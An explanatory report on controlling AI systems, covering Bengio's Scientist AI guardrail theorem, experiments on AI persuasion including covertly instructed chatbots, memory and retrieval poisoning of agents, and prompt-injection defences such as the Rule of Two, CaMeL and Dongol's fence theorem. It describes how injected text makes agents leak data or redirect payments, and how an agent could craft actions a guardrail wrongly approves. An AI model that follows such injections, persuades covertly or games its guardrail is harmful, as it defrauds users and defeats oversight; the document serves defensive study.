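The theorem concerns the chance that this kind of training produces a dangerous predictor. It starts from a prior P₀, which assigns initial probabilities to different accounts of the world. Conditioning on the fixed dataset Dₙ gives the posterior Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ), which provides the ideal answer to every question given that evidence. The trained predictor Q approximates Pₙ and keeps no memory from one question to the next. A loss J(Q) measures how far Q is from Pₙ and equals zero only when they agree on every question.

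People then specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor Q to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. (If an event has probability p, its log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. Because the guardrail relies on estimates from the same predictor it is checking, it can fail if the predictor underestimates harm.

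A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system, over its whole deployment, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds come from the ideal posterior Pₙ, so this classification reflects the best reading of the available evidence.

Next, sort all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is that at every step of training

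probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the overall probability is an average of the dangerous shares in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each. No share exceeds C × R, so the average can't either. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in ten thousand.

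The bound is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 safety-critical replies to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies in the harmful direction. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

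Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. It is so small mainly because it treats the 10,000 mistakes as independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single bad generalisation, such as a tendency to underrate harms that build up slowly, could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues require the loss to give real weight to questions about harm, so this tendency would worsen a predictor's score, but that doesn't show how common the tendency is among predictors with equally bad scores.

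Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Training does contain a signal for accuracy, which is why it often produces accurate predictors even though they are extremely rare among random networks. Comparing predictors only within a band of similar accuracy removes the effect of that signal. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for instance through goals that form inside the network. Bengio and colleagues accept that such goals might never appear in the system's stated explanations, but they expect the resulting pattern of errors to be rare.

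Nobody can yet compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The theorem expresses a vague hope about honest training in terms of these two quantities, but most of the evidence for safety still has to come from estimating them.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero, the nonprofit through which Bengio is developing the design, explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse, so a fraudster could still ask which forged invoice would look most convincing. It also doesn't cover unintended errors, such as giving too low a probability of fraud for a new kind of forgery.

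Many answers could each pass the guardrail but together cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the ideal posterior itself stays within the safety limit over a full deployment. They leave agents built on a predictor and groups of interacting predictors to later work.

The gap concerning agents matters most commercially. Until recently, the main practical objection to the Scientist AI was, in Wiblin's summary, that "the world wants agents". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes how to build an agent from the predictor. A program can query the predictor for the probability that a given action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose actions. This restores the execution step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

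Bengio also explains why using a predictor as a guardrail for a separately trained agent might fail. A clever agent could learn to propose actions that the predictor wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. This can be partly remedied by having the predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system can reject an action when the answer is unreliable. Bengio expects similar guarantees to hold for an agent trained on the same principles, but the 2026 theorem doesn't prove them.

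*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay written before the theorem, argues that the training method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. The theorem addresses part of this criticism by giving conditions under which hidden goals would be unlikely. It does not cover what people do with an accurate predictor, and a company that wants an agent can put the predictor in a loop.

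### Is text an action?

If text can reliably change what people do, a question-answering system can do more than its lack of tools suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control was a chat about a neutral topic.

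| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, these 43 used more checkable claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

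The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This is containment applied to text. It weakened the system's influence without retraining, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

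The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied. A clerk who is supposed to catch a system's errors by reading its answers could therefore read every word and still not know which claims are true.

The AI also changed people's behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. Fading matters less when the effect has to last only until someone makes a single decision, such as a clerk approving a payment.

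All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez and colleagues studied more ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot. After letting the voters get used to it for four weeks, they randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

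Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted answers by about 21 percentage points. The secret persuasion shifted them by about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. The arguments were also weak. Among people who received at least one because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. They typically saw only a few sentences in a conversation about something else.

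Participants in the secret group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could find it by sending the same questions repeatedly. That is an advantage over an agent that can act through many tools. The test had limits. The researchers chose a subject on which opinions should move easily, but they kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the model to persuade.

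The two experiments are consistent if text is a kind of action that has a strong effect when a person has come to discuss the issue at stake, and a weak one when the system has to wait for a chance to raise it. In both experiments, people had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results measure what text can do, but not how often a system would try to persuade someone unprompted.

A clerk who consults a system about invoices is closer to the first situation, because every question gives the system a chance to influence the clerk. But the clerk can check bank details against a contract, which nobody can do with an opinion about basic income. The company could limit the system to short answers and have the clerk check the details before reading its advice.

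## What changes when a system retrieves documents or remembers?

A clerk checking an answer about bank details against the contract first has to find the contract. A retrieval system finds it, gives it to the model and can show it to the clerk beside the answer. This makes the answer easier to check, but the answer now depends on whoever wrote the documents. If the system also stores notes for later use, its answers depend on its own past work too.

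### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, software builds an index. It splits the company's contracts, emails and old invoices into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the clerk asks where to pay supplier A, the software converts the question into a vector and looks for the passages with the closest vectors, often combining this with a keyword search. It then adds the best few passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer.

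None of these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company can therefore correct an answer by correcting a document, without retraining the model. If the assistant relies on an expired contract, an employee can look up which passage the model received, replace the contract and update the index.

A log of retrieved passages shows what the model received, but not how much they affected its answer. Deleting a document from the collection doesn't remove anything the model learned from another copy during training.

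### Who can influence the answer

Anyone who can add to the collection can influence the answers. For the invoice assistant, this includes every supplier, because the collection contains their emails.

A fraudster may not need many documents to influence what a system retrieves. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampering with retrieved text, added ten informative passages to an index of short evidence sentences because the original sentences were often too terse to support a full answer. Searches then usually returned an added passage on the right topic, and the added passages made up a substantial share of the retrieved text. They were harmless, and the test had only 37 distinct questions, but a fraudster who can guess what a clerk will ask could write passages that are retrieved in the same way.

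Adding records to a collection reduces the harm from bad ones but doesn't eliminate it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this on two systems that store records and retrieve some of them for each task. Going from 50 to 500 records lowered the benchmark's overall measure of corruption by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. Accuracy without poisoning also fell by 1 to 8 points, which suggests that the extra records displaced useful ones too.

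The company could let only its own staff add documents, but an invoice assistant that can't read suppliers' emails isn't very useful. Some designs instead keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

### Why state makes testing harder

A system that carries state can be written as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), o(t)).

Here s(t) is the state at step t, and o(t) is what the system observes at that step, such as a question, an email or a tool's result. The function f stands for the model and the software around it. The system's next action depends on both its state and the latest observation.

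A stateless system carries nothing over from one input to the next, so a tester can try inputs one at a time and in any order. Restarting it restores the same system the tester examined. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the tester may have to repeat each input, but every repeat starts from the same state. A retrieval system with a fixed collection of documents is almost as easy to test, because the tester can treat the collection as part of the input, but a collection that people edit every day becomes part of the system's state.

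Suppose a system can receive 50 distinguishable observations. If it is stateless, 50 tests cover them all. If it works for ten steps and every earlier observation can affect what it does, there are 50¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁷. Testing them all would take about 3,000 years at a million tests per second.

State complicates testing less when many histories lead to the same state. The monitor that enforces "no payment without approval" has two states and two events, so four checks cover it however long it runs. But an agent that rereads the full record of its work is in a different state after almost every history. Summarising the record merges some histories, but the tester then has to account for what the summary left out.

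### Four time scales of state

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe four nested time scales on which a language model carries state. Suppose the clerk asks whether to pay an invoice. On the fastest scale, information passes between tokens, which are words or parts of words. On the second, each layer of the network transforms the previous layer's intermediate results, called activations. On the third, a pass through all the layers produces one new token, which joins the partial reply that the model reads on its next pass. On the slowest, the finished reply and the clerk's response join the context for the next exchange.

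A step on a slower time scale finishes only after all the faster steps within it have finished. For example, when a model with 40 layers writes a 100-token reply, it runs 4,000 layer steps but completes only one step of the conversation. Training, which changes the weights, is slower than all four and normally ends before anyone uses the system.

Engineers with access to a model's internals can read and directly adjust its activations. But when the model exchanges information with the outside world, part of the state lies outside the model, so a controller of that exchange can only add to the context and observe what the model does.

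Adding corrections to the conversation may not be enough to control a model. Amo Alonso and Pavone report an experiment in which feedback was used to steer a small model, Gemma3-4B, to different levels of formality. After five turns, the levels reachable from at least 90% of starting contexts covered barely half of the range.

### What a restart clears

Someone who has to stop and repair a system most needs to know where its state is stored. The conversation holds the user's messages, retrieved passages, tool results and current plan. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) calls this working memory and distinguishes it from longer-lasting stores of past work, general knowledge and user preferences.

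A memory store brings saved information into new conversations. In the simplest design that *PersistBench* (2026) describes, the software places every stored statement about the user in the model's input ahead of each new question. This changes the model's input but not its weights.

The surroundings hold the rest, including files, cached copies of documents, database entries and services that other agents may share.

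| Where the state is | Example from the invoice assistant | After a restart | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The emails it has read today and its plan for paying | Gone, unless the software reloads it | A new conversation |
| Memory store | A note that supplier A has a new account | Still there | Removing the note and everything derived from it, or restoring an earlier copy |
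| Surroundings | Changed bank details in the supplier database, a queued payment | Still there | Correcting each record; money already sent may be lost |

### Memory can cause harm without an attacker

Stored information can do damage even if nobody planted it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied office assistants that build up memory during ordinary work in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). In one of their examples, a summary combines two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

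Measuring the effect of memory takes more than counting mistakes over time. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated with or without memory as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

They therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory. They simulated about 4,000 interactions at a medical practice and another 4,000 at a university registrar's office, and saved a copy of the memory after every 200. They then gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting the tests alter the memory. They counted a failure only if the assistant with memory gave an unsafe answer, the same model without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memory.

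For most of the eight memory designs, failure rates rose as memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old records reached failure rates of about 30% to 50% on the simulated offices, while a design that favoured recent records often stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates are not estimates of how often assistants fail in normal use. Failure rates also rose with memory on randomly chosen requests, though they were lower.

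Shuffling the interactions generally preserved the trend, although it greatly weakened the effect for one design. This is slightly encouraging for testers, because if order never mattered, the 10¹⁷ histories would shrink to about 63 billion combinations, which testers could cover in under a day at a million tests per second.

A second experiment used agents that work on a developer's computer and keep notes in plain files. As unrelated, harmless notes accumulated, up to 20,000 tokens, the agents became more likely to expose passwords or other credentials. This happened in all seven combinations of model and agent software, and no agent flagged the problem.

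A separate monitor did better in the office tests. It examined the request and the retrieved records before the model answered, and caught 97% of the failures at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. Its scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so it would suit a system that can respond to an alarm with little disruption, for example by answering without memory.

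### What happens when someone plants a false memory

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A document from an attacker describes a temporary payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details but not the end date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

Chen and colleagues ran their benchmark of 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent encountered malicious content during an ordinary task and later received a different, harmless task in a new session. On average, the content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76.1%, let it influence its decisions in 53.7%, and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. The agents therefore disregarded some of what they recalled, but when it influenced their decisions, harm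 usually followed. The tests assumed that the content had reached the agent, and the researchers designed the later tasks to prompt its recall, so these figures measure vulnerability, not how often such attacks happen.

Repair was also unreliable. When asked to clean up their memory, the agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%. The result depended on the whole system, since with the same model and type of memory, the rate of successful repairs ranged from 87.6% under one agent program to 21.2% under another.

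An agent is more likely to notice a false memory if it still has other information to check it against. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered entries in an agent's working memory during tasks that it had otherwise completed successfully. When the researchers changed the plan right after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end. When they made changes midway, the agent often noticed because it could check the conversation history. The study was qualitative and gives no detection rates, but it suggests that restarting an agent can remove the evidence that would have exposed a false memory, since a restart clears the conversation but keeps the memory.

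### Why deleting a record is not enough

Deleting a bad record does not always remove its information from the system. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an agent a secret code, let the software build a summary of the agent's records, and then deleted the original record. A single question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of 200 cases built from unfamiliar material. Matched agents that had never seen the code never revealed it.

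That result is partly due to the test's design, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a more informative second test, the memory held the parts of the code separately, with a public rule for combining them, and three different models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting everything derived from the original record brought recovery to zero, but the benchmark had a complete list of which items came from which records, which few companies are likely to have.

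A bad record can also affect a conversation already under way. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the record from memory left the leak rate unchanged, at 86% to 100% across three sets of tasks, because the information remained in the conversation's answers, summaries and plans. Telling the agent to forget worked no better under close questioning, as at least one of six questions drew out the information in every tested case.

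Searching the agent's output for the deleted words can miss their effect on its choices. In another test, the user withdrew a preference against one of two similar providers. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the original statement but kept the agent's own summaries, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time without stating the withdrawn reason.

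Yao and colleagues also worked out how much of a session has to be redone. Suppose a session has T steps and a forged email arrives at step τ. The states before τ are the same as if the email had never arrived, because they come from the same starting state and the same observations. From τ onwards, each state is computed from the whole of the one before, so without tracing the influence of individual tokens, nobody can certify any of them as clean. In the worst case, an exact repair must therefore recompute

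T − τ + 1

steps. If the email arrives at step 30 of 40, the first 29 steps can stay and the last 11 must run again.

Their method restores the state from just before the bad information arrived, removes that information and replays the rest. In their tests, the removed information left no more trace than it did after a full restart, and the method recomputed 133 tokens on average instead of 1,235. It requires a detailed log, and it can't undo actions outside the system, such as paying the fraudster at step 35.

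### The invoice assistant with and without memory

Without memory, the assistant starts a new conversation for each invoice. The software retrieves the contract and the supplier's bank details from records that the assistant can't edit. A forged email may still mislead the assistant about one invoice, but it won't remember the email when it handles the next one. If something goes wrong, an employee can investigate by running the same invoice again with the same documents. However, the clerk may have to explain every month that supplier A always sends its credit notes separately.

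A clerk has to explain something only once to an assistant with memory. But the assistant can also turn a forged email from May into a note about supplier A's preferred account, and may use that note in July, when the email is no longer in its context. An employee who wants to reproduce the mistake needs the memory as it was in July. Repairing the mistake requires finding the note, any summaries that include it, and every payment it affected.

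The company could keep much of the benefit by recording a source and an expiry date for each note and saving a copy of the memory every day. It could also require the assistant to take bank details only from the protected supplier records. A false note about credit notes would then waste some time, but it couldn't redirect a payment.

These precautions work only if the assistant can't change the supplier records. If it can, any forged bank details it saves there will remain after a restart, even in the version without memory.

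## How much control comes from limiting what an agent can do?

If the invoice assistant has no permission to change the supplier records, no forged email can make it change them, however convincing. The company doesn't have to trust the model's judgement, because the database rejects the change. This is an example of least privilege, the principle that each program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, along with complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every protected object.

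Neither principle gives much control alone. A ban on payments is useless if some actions go unchecked, as in the example of the code tool with a hidden route to the bank. And a monitor that checks every call prevents little if the rules permit nearly all of them.

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a fixed workflow, because an engineer can read the steps and list the permissions each one needs. A free-running agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows in advance which permissions a job will need. A company that wants the agent to finish unusual jobs has to grant permissions that most jobs don't need.

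### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that are fairly harmless alone can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the text it reads can use prompt injection, placing instructions in that text, to make the agent look up private data and send it out.

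The invoice assistant has this combination once it can read suppliers' emails, open contracts and write replies. Removing the reply tool may not be enough, because the assistant could still send data out in many other ways, such as loading an image from a web address containing a confidential price. Companies have mostly responded to reported attacks by closing the outgoing route, which protects the data but doesn't stop the model from following the attacker's instructions.

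The trifecta covers only data theft. A fraudster who wants a payment doesn't need any private data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses broader categories. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

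Under a 2019 guideline from Google's Chrome browser team, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). Meta adapted the idea for agents. An agent that needs the full combination restricted by Meta's version must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

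The company could apply Meta's rule to the invoice assistant in three ways. It could let the assistant read only messages from senders it trusts, although a fraudster may have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could let the assistant read and answer any email, but keep it away from the contracts, the supplier records and the bank. Or it could let the assistant read everything and draft payments that a clerk must release. Meta also permits a one-way switch during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

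People disagree about what the categories should cover. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of "changing state" because the trifecta had left out harms other than data theft. But a commentary on Meta's post, also called *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether "state" includes the agent's internal state. If saving a note to memory doesn't count as changing state, an assistant could read a forged email, open a contract and save a false note without breaking the rule. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but the note would still be in memory when that session began.

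"Sensitive systems" is also open to interpretation. An assistant that reads and pays invoices has all three of Meta's properties if the bank account counts as a sensitive system, but a company that thinks only about private data might count only two. It is safer to count both the bank account and the memory. Even then, the rule is a minimum, as Meta acknowledges, because it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or unnecessary permissions.

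### Six restricted designs

An agent can sometimes keep all its tools if its designers control how untrusted text reaches them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, each of which must prevent untrusted text the agent has read from triggering a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so every design gives up some tasks in return for more security.

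The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model turns the clerk's request into one of several predefined actions, such as "list the invoices due this week", and never receives the result. Text in an invoice therefore can't influence the model.

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. To process an invoice, it might plan to read the invoice, find the matching order and queue a payment. Text in the invoice can't add a call to the list, but it can affect the contents of a planned call, such as the payment amount.

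Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for files containing this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model answers yes or no for each file, and another model then writes the email. A malicious file can make the model reading it wrongly answer yes, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

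Willison's dual-model design is more flexible. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model might find the total on an invoice and store it in a variable. The privileged model can then request a payment of that amount without receiving the number, which ordinary software fills in. The code-then-execute design extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program with such variables.

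Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own request. A clerk might paste a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction into a question. The software turns the question into a database search, then deletes the original wording before the model writes its reply, so the hidden instruction can't affect the reply.

| Design | What a forged invoice can still do | Work the assistant can no longer do |
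|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing through the model | Anything that depends on reading the invoice |
| Plan-then-execute | Change the details of a planned call | Respond to surprises, such as a missing purchase order |
| Map-reduce | Give false answers about itself | Use information that doesn't fit the restricted answer |
| Dual model | Put a false value into a variable | Let the privileged model change its plan after reading the invoice |
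| Code-then-execute | Put a false value into a variable, or affect which of the program's branches runs | Take steps that the program doesn't contain |
| Context minimisation | Whatever the rest of the design allows | Answer questions that depend on the clerk's exact wording |

Most of these designs don't stop the assistant from using false values. If it takes the account number from the invoice, a fraudster can put their own number there and receive the money without changing the sequence of calls. The company therefore also needs rules about where each value may come from.

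### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such rules to the code-then-execute design. For one invoice, the privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(1047)
amount  = quarantined_model("find the total", invoice)
account = supplier_records("supplier A").account
pay(account, amount)
```

A trusted interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. For example, the company could require that the account number come from the supplier records and that the amount match an approved order. A line in the invoice could make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but the policy would block that payment. The line also couldn't add a second payment to the program.

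Limiting what an agent can do can greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. In one set of tests in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a guardrail that screens untrusted text before the agent processes it, kept task completion at 90% and let 7.5% of attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but far fewer tasks were completed, and some injections succeeded when the policies were off. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters.

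A low rate of successful attacks in a fixed test is weak evidence that a filter is secure, so these figures alone are not a good reason to prefer PromptArmor. Willison reports that adaptive testing, in which attackers keep revising their attacks, has defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. CaMeL's protection against new tool calls doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so wording a malicious invoice more cleverly doesn't help an attacker get past it.

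Newer systems suggest that the loss in completed tasks from limiting an agent isn't fixed. RANDORI, the system introduced in *The LLMbda Calculus*, achieved near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as the baseline. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to groups of agents and tested it with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.0% with the extended version. The agents completed fewer tasks under the extended version, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. A likely reason is that the model has to write a complete program in advance, which requires planning ability.

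Designers can also reduce the loss by dividing the work differently. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements of agents and tools and found that giving the sensitive tools to specific agents can help. For example, the company could let one agent read emails and another access the bank, so that strict rules about payments don't interfere with ordinary correspondence.

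*SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. CaMeL checks these policies one call at a time, so it can't express a rule about a whole run, such as "every invoice that the assistant opens ends up paid or disputed". *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a program against such rules before the program runs. Schneider's result showed that a monitor with access only to the steps so far can't enforce a rule like the invoice one, but a checker that has the whole program can also examine the steps to come.

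Some attacks would remain possible even with perfect policies on the flow of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to make a payment that a document describes. The document is supposed to determine the payment, so tracking where information went can't distinguish a genuine document from a forged one. Several independent systems failed on the same kind of case. Paying invoices is this kind of task, so the company still has to check each invoice against something the supplier doesn't control, such as the purchase order.

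### A comparison with an agent that never obeys

Tests can find successful attacks but can't show that none exist. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) introduces PlanTERS, a framework for proving whether a defence prevents leaks. It covers agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted text.

The main difficulty is defining a leak. Noninterference would forbid the assistant from revealing anything that depends on private data, but useful assistants reveal such information all the time. Suppose the company lets any supplier ask when its invoice will be paid. A supplier could hide the instruction "send me the payment date" in an email about something else. If the assistant obeys, the injection has worked, but the supplier has learned nothing it couldn't have learned by asking. But if the hidden instruction gets the assistant to reveal a competitor's prices, the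 supplier has learned something it had no legitimate way to find out.

Dongol separates these cases by comparing the real agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Two secrets, s₁ and s₂, form a leak if an attacker can send the same text in both cases and observe different behaviour. The real agent is *relatively secure* if

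(s₁, s₂) leaks from the real agent ⇒ (s₁, s₂) leaks from the reference agent.

The attacker may send the reference agent a different text. In the example, a supplier could learn the payment date from the reference agent by asking a genuine question, so the hidden request for the date reveals nothing extra. No question would make the reference agent reveal another supplier's prices, so the real agent fails the test if an injection gets it to reveal them. The company doesn't need to write a separate list of what the assistant may disclose, because the plan already determines it.

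The definition can be too lenient. Suppose the plan lets a supplier name one price and learn whether it equals the most the company would pay, and an injection makes the real agent reveal that maximum. The real agent still passes, because a supplier could distinguish any two possible maximums through the reference agent by naming one of them. But the injection gives the supplier the exact figure, which is more than the single yes or no the reference agent would give. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the text sent to the reference agent can't depend on the secret. The main theorem also holds under this version.

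### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that takes tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text. Dongol proves that every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent as they run in parallel. They behave identically until the first untrusted read, when the monitor revokes the tools. If an injection later causes the real agent's model to call a revoked tool, the monitor silently denies the call and its state stays the same. The reference agent waits during that step, and then both agents continue with the plan. The attacker therefore sees the same messages in the same order from both.

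The theorem covers every possible plan and a wide range of model behaviour, but it has conditions. Each injection must be a single tool call. The call can contain any secret in the agent's memory, but the schedule for when the model obeys injections must be fixed in advance and can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the agent runs indefinitely, the model must not keep obeying injections forever, because the plan would then never advance.

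The surrounding software must also send every tool call and every untrusted read through the monitor, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. It must hide refusals from the attacker and keep the attacker from writing to sources that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, for example, doesn't count as trusted.

If an injection can run a whole program, the basic fence is no longer enough. For example, a plan might reply to each email with its subject line. An injected program could replace the stored subject line with a confidential price, which the plan's own reply would then reveal. Running the injected program in a sandbox that discards its changes can prevent this, as long as the fence also blocks further reads.

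Long-term memory can also defeat a fence that revokes an agent's tools after it reads untrusted content. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. ChatGPT loaded the instruction into later conversations and leaked the user's messages through image URLs. A fence that restores the tools at the start of each session fails against this attack unless the monitor treats loading the memory as another untrusted read and revokes the tools again.

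Limiting an agent's tools restricts its planned work as much as it restricts injected instructions. If the assistant loses its email tool after reading a supplier's message, it can't reply to the supplier. Dongol's test doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent can't reply either. A monitor that denies every call is still relatively secure, so designers have to measure completed tasks separately.

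### Why a late fence fails

A designer might try to avoid this drawback by putting up the fence later. Suppose the assistant reads a supplier's email, opens a confidential contract and then disables its email tool. An injection in the email can make the assistant leak the contract before the tool is disabled. If the designer moves the fence to just before the contract is opened, the assistant can no longer leak the contract, but it can still leak private information that was in its memory from the start. To protect both, the fence must go up before the assistant reads the email.

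The fence takes its name from a remedy for Spectre, a family of attacks on computer processors. A processor predicts which instructions it will need and runs them early, which can reveal secrets. Engineers can put a barrier just before an instruction that would leak them, because that instruction is already in the program. A prompt injection, however, supplies the leaking call itself, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the injection, so no later point in the plan is safe.

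### Approving a tool and approving an exact call

Human approval can let the assistant use a tool after it has read untrusted text, but the security depends on what the person approves. Suppose the clerk approves a reply to a supplier, and the monitor then allows one message. Before the reply is sent, the model follows an injected instruction and emails a confidential price to the fraudster. The monitor allows this because the clerk has approved the use of the email tool. This also uses up the approval, so the real reply never goes out.

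The clerk could instead approve the exact message, including its recipient. An injected message then passes only if it is identical to the approved one. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure timing. If the injection tries to send a secret that equals the approved reply, the reply goes out one step early, so the attacker learns that they match.

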